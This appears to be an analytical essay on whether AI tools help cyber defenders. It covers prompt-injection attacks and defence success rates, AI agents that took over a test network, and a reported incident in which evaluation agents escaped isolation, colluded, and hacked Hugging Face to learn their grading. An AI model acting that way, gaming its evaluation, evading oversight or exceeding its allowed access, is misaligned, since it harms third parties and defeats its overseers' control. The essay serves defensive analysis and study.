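A second AI can sometimes detect when the first is hostile. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave models the records of these games without the questions. Given ten rounds of play, OpenAI's o3 told honest stretches from hostile ones with 82% accuracy, while GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Given a single round, no model flagged anything without extra training. After training on 50 examples, a small model flagged every hostile round, but also 17.8%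 of honest ones. If those false flags were independent and three flags triggered an alarm, an honest assistant would have about a one in four chance of setting it off within ten rounds.

### Advice and action

A compromised assistant that only gives advice does harm mainly by misleading the person who trusts it. It can also leak information if it can send data out. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden text in an email make an office assistant pass on documents without the user clicking anything. If an agent can isolate machines or change accounts, David C suggests assuming the worst case, that the attacker can use those powers directly.

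An attacker may be able to exploit an agent's own rules without planting any text. Suppose a company's agent locks any account whose password seems to have been stolen. On the morning of payday, an attacker who has no passwords fakes the signs of theft on 200 accounts, and the agent locks them all within a minute. Nobody has broken in and the agent has followed its rules, but 200 people can't work. If the help desk needs ten minutes to check each person's identity and restore the account, the whole job takes about 33 hours of work, or more than eight hours for a staff of four.

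A limit on the number of accounts that the agent can lock would prevent most of this, but it would also help a real thief:

| | Assistant that advises | Agent without a limit | Agent limited to five locks an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 faked thefts | 20 hours of analysts' time, at six minutes per alarm | 200 people locked out | Five people locked out in the first hour |
| 200 real thefts | Accounts stay open until an analyst reaches each alarm | All accounts locked within a minute | 195 accounts still open after the first minute |

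Locking an account after an alarm is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is the share of such alarms that are real, L is the harm from leaving a stolen account open and C is the harm from locking an innocent one. If half of the alarms are real, the agent should lock accounts whenever L is greater than C. If an attacker then adds 18 fake alarms for each real one, p drops to 5%, and locking is worthwhile only if L is more than 19 times C. A threshold that engineers set when there is no attack can therefore be badly wrong during one. Milder responses avoid much of this problem. For example, asking for a second proof of identity stops most thieves but takes an innocent employee less than a minute.

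Planted text produces wrong answers more easily than wrong actions. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks where the attacker wanted a wrong answer and 8% of tasks where the attacker wanted the agent to change something. The figures for the weakest agent were 97% and 91%. Even with Sonnet 5, wrong actions would be the greater risk if each did more than about five times as much harm as a wrong answer, which could easily be the case in a security operations centre.

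### How well do the protections hold?

The most promising protection is least privilege, which means giving a tool only the permissions its current task requires. It works best when ordinary software enforces the limits, because planted text can't override them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such system, Progent. It cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it did no better. However, the paper tested only one attack of that kind, which was written by hand and tried on one fairly weak model.

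If a residual rate of 4.2% meant that every attempt had an independent 4.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the rules forbid an action outright, every attempt at it will fail. Successful attacks should then be confined to actions that the rules permit, and an organisation can list those in advance and ask which ones it could tolerate.

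David C repeats a rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly, the rule would stop a security agent from doing anything, since nearly everything it reads may come from an attacker. One way around this is for a model to read the logs and fill in a short form, which a separate program then acts on within fixed limits. The form can still be wrong, as the 33% in the log experiment shows, but it can't contain a new command.

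Separating untrusted text from instructions inside the prompt helps, though less reliably. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a content filter cut the attack success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%. Marked boundaries in the prompt lowered it to 23.4%, and the complete set of protections to 8.7%. Determined attackers have done much better against defences like these. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one study in which attacks got past all eight published defences tested more than half the time, and another in which they got past twelve more than 90% of the time.

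Checks on a tool's output can be extremely reliable if they are easy to define. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an output filter let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds. A filter like this could keep a tool from revealing passwords, but it couldn't verify a "harmless" verdict, because that requires the same judgement the attacker has just corrupted.

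Independent logs make it possible to discover an attack, though they don't stop it. They should record what the tool read and wrote and every action it tried, and be stored where the tool can't alter them. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their texts, so a run of failed actions may be an early warning. Analysts also need to see the original evidence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a tool list the specific log fields behind any "harmless" verdict, which would let an analyst check it quickly.

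Requiring confirmation for irreversible actions helps only if whoever confirms them checks them carefully. AI Now warns of "prompt fatigue", in which people who face constant requests approve them without thinking. The students at William & Mary ran nearly everything their assistant suggested, so as approvers they would have stopped almost nothing. Software can also make bad approval decisions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a case in which an automatic approval system let Claude start a malicious program. When Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the program, the system blocked the command.

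Willison advises running such agents in an isolated environment without passwords or keys, and restricting what they can reach on the network. That suits an agent that examines suspicious code. An agent that locks accounts needs power over them, so its owners would do better to require human approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo. With three requests a day instead of three hundred, an analyst can phone the people affected before approving each one.

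## Does augmentation shift the balance against AI-driven attackers?

AI tools make defenders faster, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they have moved the balance in defenders' favour. Attackers have gained from the same technology and need permission from fewer people to use it. In late 2026, AI agents broke into a well-protected test network in every completed run, although no security team was present to stop them. Some of the most useful changes for defenders may be organisational, such as deciding in advance what software may do by itself.

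### When both sides gain

A tool that halves the cost of stopping an attack still leaves defenders worse off if AI cuts attackers' costs by more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws to study what happens when both sides invest more. The models use contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning. In both models, more investment by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

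In an invasion with few soldiers on either side, the invader can find an unguarded stretch of border. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, extra invaders meet resistance wherever they go.

Software flaws can run out in a similar way. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share s of them, independently. If defenders repair everything they find, a given flaw is open to attack with probability s × (1 − s). If they repair only a share f of what they find, the probability is s × (1 − f·s). The chance that attackers have at least one of the ten flaws to use is then:

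chance of an opening = 1 − [1 − s(1 − f·s)]¹⁰

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 83% | 86% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 80% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 99.9% |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, the danger rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls. More generally, it peaks at s = 1/(2f), where s is the share of flaws each side finds and f is the share of their own findings that defenders repair. Defenders therefore have to repair more than half of what they find before extra searching by both sides can reduce the danger. Maintainers had fixed at most 17% of the Glasswing findings that reached them, though many of those reports were recent and repairs were catching up.

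The example treats the two searches as independent. If both sides used the same model, attackers would mostly find flaws that defenders already knew about, which would help any defender who had repaired them. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that their result might help explain the effects of AI that scales up existing capabilities. The result doesn't show which part of the curve a particular defender is on, and a small charity may be on a different part from a bank.

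### Technical problems and political ones

Defenders start with some advantages. They know which machines they own, can look for weaknesses before anyone attacks, and can give an AI tool information that outsiders lack. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, told The Straits Times that leading models learn about security from public reports, which are less useful than internal data such as a network's configuration. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) list strengthening systems and detecting threats among the ways AI could help, in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

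Defenders can also run an attacking agent against their own network and fix the weaknesses it finds. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, cites a Stanford study in which an agent did better than most human professionals at some kinds of authorised break-in testing on live company networks.

Acting on what the tools find is harder. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker wants to know whether an attack will work and how to avoid detection. A defender who wants software to lock accounts must also settle who pays for it, who may read the logs and who is responsible when the payroll department can't log in.

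Setting up a security operations centre shows how long this takes. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon says an organisation first has to agree on legal questions and policies, then export data from live systems to a new platform, before anyone can respond to an alarm. He concludes that AI-enabled attacks will grow while autonomous defence may struggle to keep up, which he calls an inconvenient truth. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology expects AI to spread about as slowly as earlier technologies. Its essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the related argument that slow adoption delays the benefits of AI, but an attacker can do harm without going through an organisation's adoption process.

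Flake's maxim exaggerates the difference between attackers and defenders. A state's hackers need authorisation too, and criminals have to get hold of capable models and collect ransoms without being caught. But attackers are rarely held responsible for breaking something on a victim's network, which probably does make it much easier for them to experiment.

The obstacles also vary by task. Chismon notes that defenders already use offensive techniques at little risk to the business, for example by testing an application before it goes live and reporting the flaws to its developers. In that kind of work, a defender can use AI almost as freely as an attacker can. Shutting down part of a live network is riskier. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a wrong defensive action can disrupt a hospital or public service as much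 as the attack would. His warning against hasty automation is a little more credible because his company sells security products. So AI may well favour defenders before an attack and attackers once one is under way.

### A race against breakout time

An intrusion in progress is a race. The defender contains it on the first machine if:

detection + triage + approval + containment < breakout time

CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. The company benefits when customers feel rushed, and its figures cover only the intrusions it observed, but they are a reasonable starting point for an example.

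The times in this table are invented. "AI detection and containment" means software does those two steps ten times as fast as before, and "AI triage" means it also does triage ten times as fast. In the last column, managers have approved the containment action in advance.

| Minutes | Before AI | AI detection and containment | AI triage as well | Containment approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
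| Detection | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Triage | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Approval | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Containment | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 50 | 36.5 | 23 | 3 |
| Races won | 18% | 28% | 45% | 90% |

Making detection and containment ten times as fast shortens the whole response by only about a quarter, because people still spend 35 minutes on triage and approval. If the software did every step except approval instantly, the response would still take 20 minutes.

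The last row accounts for variation around the 29-minute average, assuming that breakout times follow an exponential distribution, in which many intruders are much faster than average and a few are much slower. The defender then wins a share e^(−T/29) of races, where T is the total response time in minutes. With a 23-minute response, the defender loses more than half the time, even though the response is faster than the average breakout. Real breakout times may follow a different pattern, but any wide spread has a similar effect.

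If attackers also use AI and halve their average breakout time to 14.5 minutes, the team with AI triage wins 20% of its races, barely more than the 18% it won before either side had AI. Its augmentation gain is still large, since it would win only 3% without the tools. The team that approved containment in advance wins 81%.

Even that team loses to an intruder who moves to another machine after 27 seconds. Alarms don't help much at that speed, so the defender has to rely on measures already in place, such as limits on which machines can connect to each other.

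### Approving actions in advance

The 20 minutes for approval are mostly waiting time. Suppose one duty manager can decide an average of 15 requests an hour, and 12 arrive. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to decide than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to decision as 1 / (15 − 12) of an hour, or 20 minutes. If 14 requests arrive each hour, the average rises to 1 / (15 − 14), or one hour.

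Two extra requests an hour to the manager have tripled the delay. An attacker with AI agents could easily add that many requests by attacking more often, even if no single attack improved. Faster detection can have the same effect if it results in more requests.

Approving some actions in advance, by contrast, shortens the wait for decisions that still need a person. If managers have already approved the actions in half of the 12 hourly requests, only six an hour reach the duty manager, and the average time to a decision falls from 20 minutes to under seven.

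The best actions to authorise in advance are those that staff can easily undo, such as cutting a laptop off from the network. Someone with authority decides once that software may do this whenever an alarm meets certain conditions. The organisation still has to debate the risk of disrupting work such as payroll, but it can do so before an intrusion rather than during one. The decision should also cover when the permission lapses, because an attacker can fake alarms to make the software lock out innocent staff.

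This arrangement is augmentation only in a loose sense. Nobody approves each action, so people are at best supervising ("on the loop"), and much of the gain comes from removing them from the urgent part. They still choose which actions are allowed and under what conditions, and they can do this with more time and better information.

Chismon recommends a more cautious approach. The ITPro article describes an NCSC framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the least risky ones first, often tasks that only provide advice to a person. This is a sensible way to avoid accidents, but in the race above it shortens triage and leaves the approval queue unchanged. An organisation that stops there will have only what the third column of the table describes, though it may think it has what is in the fourth.

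Going further requires proof that an action is as harmless as it looks. Chismon wants research on whether AI could provide it, for example by showing from traffic logs that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, or by analysing a program to list every network connection it could ever make. With that proof, software could close the unused routes with little risk of cutting off a customer. It could do this before any attack, so it wouldn't have to act faster than the attacker. Chismon expects the research to take time and tells organisations not to wait for it.

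The UK government has more ambitious plans. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a proposed national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and essential services. Cyber Shield would have to solve the permission problem for many organisations at once, including some with machines they consider too risky to restart.

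### AI attackers on test networks

AISI has tested AI attackers on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range it described as small and weakly defended. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models had solved it by 1 December.

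The Zero Energy range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. Earlier ranges contained a route that the designers had planted for the attacker to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that this one had none. The agents were told to take control of the research systems and had to work out how.

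| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that rate would be alarming at $168 a run.

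Keeping one analyst on watch day and night takes nearly five people working 35 hours a week. If each costs $100,000 a year, an invented but not unusual figure, the post costs about $480,000 a year. At these prices, that would pay the model fees for more than 2,800 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's. The comparison understates the analyst's value, because the analyst guards against every kind of attack at once. It also leaves out what attackers would have to spend to get past the models' safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test.

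Other conditions made the test easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the range's setup gave the agents access to internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The range also had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, no cloud services. But according to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

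The most important condition for the question of augmentation is that neither people nor AI responded to alarms. The range's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security operations centre. Haigh said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

The agents' median running time was 15.4 hours, long enough to complete the slow 50-minute response in the race example 18 times, which suggests that such a team would have had a chance. The comparison is loose, because AISI timed the agents to their final goal, which comes well after breakout, and they may have spent hours on analysis that no alarm could detect. Still, it suggests that strengthening a network helps a security team even if it doesn't keep the intruder out, because the intruder takes longer and has more chances to trigger an alarm.

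Ensign InfoSecurity, a security company, reported in August 2026 that all ten frontier models it tested broke into its test system, according to The Straits Times. At least half could not consistently steal login details and move between systems, the part of an attack that the race depends on. Given how GPT-6 Astra and its successor performed a few months later, it would be unwise to count on that weakness lasting.

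### Adding a security team to the test

Sperisen and colleagues called for tests with active defenders but warned that these are much more complex and expensive than ordinary tests, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The contest between student teams and Anthropic's agents comes closest to such a test, but no reported team combined students and agents. Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to start agents both outside and inside the network, which will show more about how agents get in than about whether anyone could stop them.

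A direct test would run the same attacking agent on the same network against people alone, AI alone and people with AI, and count how often it reached its goal. Suppose the agent succeeded in 50% of runs against people alone and 25% against people with AI. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 55 runs for each arrangement. At 15.4 hours a run, each arrangement would need nearly 850 hours of defence. The attacker's model fees would come to about $9,000. People's time would be by far the larger expense, which probably explains why such tests are rare.

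The test would also have to include ordinary working days so that the testers could count false alarms. But placing the attack within several weeks of harmless activity would again multiply the hours required.

### Decoys

A decoy is something on a network that no legitimate user needs, such as a file of fake login details. Anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. This speeds up detection if the intruder opens the decoy early, and it speeds up triage because there are few innocent explanations for opening it.

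AI attackers seem more likely than people to fall for decoys. In research Horizon3 published in June 2026, 21 AI models fell for them 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Some models did so more than 90% of the time. Antani told The Straits Times that the models learned from public security data to look for the kind of file used as a decoy. He claims that good decoys, with a process for reacting to them, can make AI attackers "completely obsolete".

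Horizon3 has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells AI that tests customers' defences, and it raised $250 million two months after publishing the research. The gap between 78.5% and 37% is large enough that a fair amount of bias would not erase it, but it may not last. Developers can train models to be more suspicious, and attackers can warn their agents about decoys. Antani himself said that a capable attacker might recognise the deception and that organisations need other protections as well.

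Decoys would still help defenders if the models became harder to fool. If an intruder meets three decoys and each has an independent 37% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. If each has a 78.5% chance, that rises to 99%. Someone who recognises one decoy will probably recognise the next, so the true figures would be lower, but several different decoys should still catch many human intruders.

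Decoys also make it easier for staff to approve automatic responses in advance. If 95% of decoy alarms are real, automatically isolating the machine is worthwhile unless cutting off an innocent one does more than 19 times as much harm as leaving an intruder alone. For an ordinary alarm that is real 12% of the time, isolation is worthwhile only if cutting off an innocent machine does less than about 14% as much harm as leaving an intruder alone. The staff who know the network are the right people to place the decoys, since they know which folders nobody opens and which ones the backup software reads every night.

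The NCSC recommended decoys in November 2026 as part of its advice on automated attack tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC sees decoys as a way to get early warning and to use up an agent's time and budget. Decoys use up the agent's time and budget even if no analyst reads the alarm.

### Attacks on live networks

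The NCSC said in July 2026 that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack complete an intrusion in the real world, SecurityWeek reported. But on 2 September, Palo Alto Networks said it had responded to a break-in where a human attacker directed a frontier model to attack a company's network. Palo Alto Networks estimated that the AI did in under ten hours what would have taken several people about two weeks. Because the two-week estimate comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, the time saved is less certain than the break-in.

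For more routine attacks, criminals have adopted tools built by security testers that use several AI agents to look for weaknesses, often with models that anyone can download. The intelligence company Infrawatch has tracked such tools on 8,105 machines, though the count presumably includes some legitimate testers. The NCSC says that these tools exploit default passwords, leaked logins and badly configured services rather than software flaws, whether new or known.

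This is fairly encouraging, because defenders can fix a default password without any AI. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites the NCSC's annual report, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The familiarity of these methods is also a reason to doubt that a better AI assistant in the security operations centre is the best use of extra money. A small organisation with a default password on its firewall would gain more from changing the password. Haigh's advice after the Zero Energy result was also familiar: take unneeded services off the internet, fix flaws within hours, and practise recovering.

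### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and, without being told to attack, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes this as the most prominent of several such incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

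OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press reports give the dates:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

Hugging Face therefore knew about the intrusion within five days of its start. The dates don't show whether a person or a program noticed it first, or how the company's staff and their tools divided the response. Knowing that would help most in comparing augmented and unaided teams.

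The delay at OpenAI is clearer. OpenAI could have switched the attackers off, but it took nine days from the start of the attack to connect them with its own evaluation. Hugging Face didn't know whom to call to end the attack, and the people at OpenAI who would have answered didn't yet know that the agents were theirs. In the race model, the agents' operator is a second defender that can contain the attack much faster, provided that someone there is watching the agents.

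The number of agents also matters. If each of the 700 set off a separate alarm, an analyst who needed six minutes per alarm would take 70 hours to read them all. Software that grouped the alarms into one incident would save nearly all of that time, so AI triage could help a great deal here even if its individual verdicts were no better than an analyst's.

Security practitioners mostly blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions and don't see the attack as a technical milestone. AI as Normal Technology agrees that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented this incident, but argues that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem that needs investment. On this view, the attack would have been easiest to stop at the company running the agents, before Hugging Face's analysts had anything to detect.

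In a separate case, AI agents acted outside the limits of one of AISI's own tests. AISI credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, according to *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, an article from the British accountants' body ICAEW. The article adds that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. The incident is weak evidence for that claim, because AISI had left the agents' internet access unrestricted, so one of the most obvious barriers was never tested. It is still a documented case of people catching what an agent did, though these people had started the agent and knew what it was supposed to be doing.
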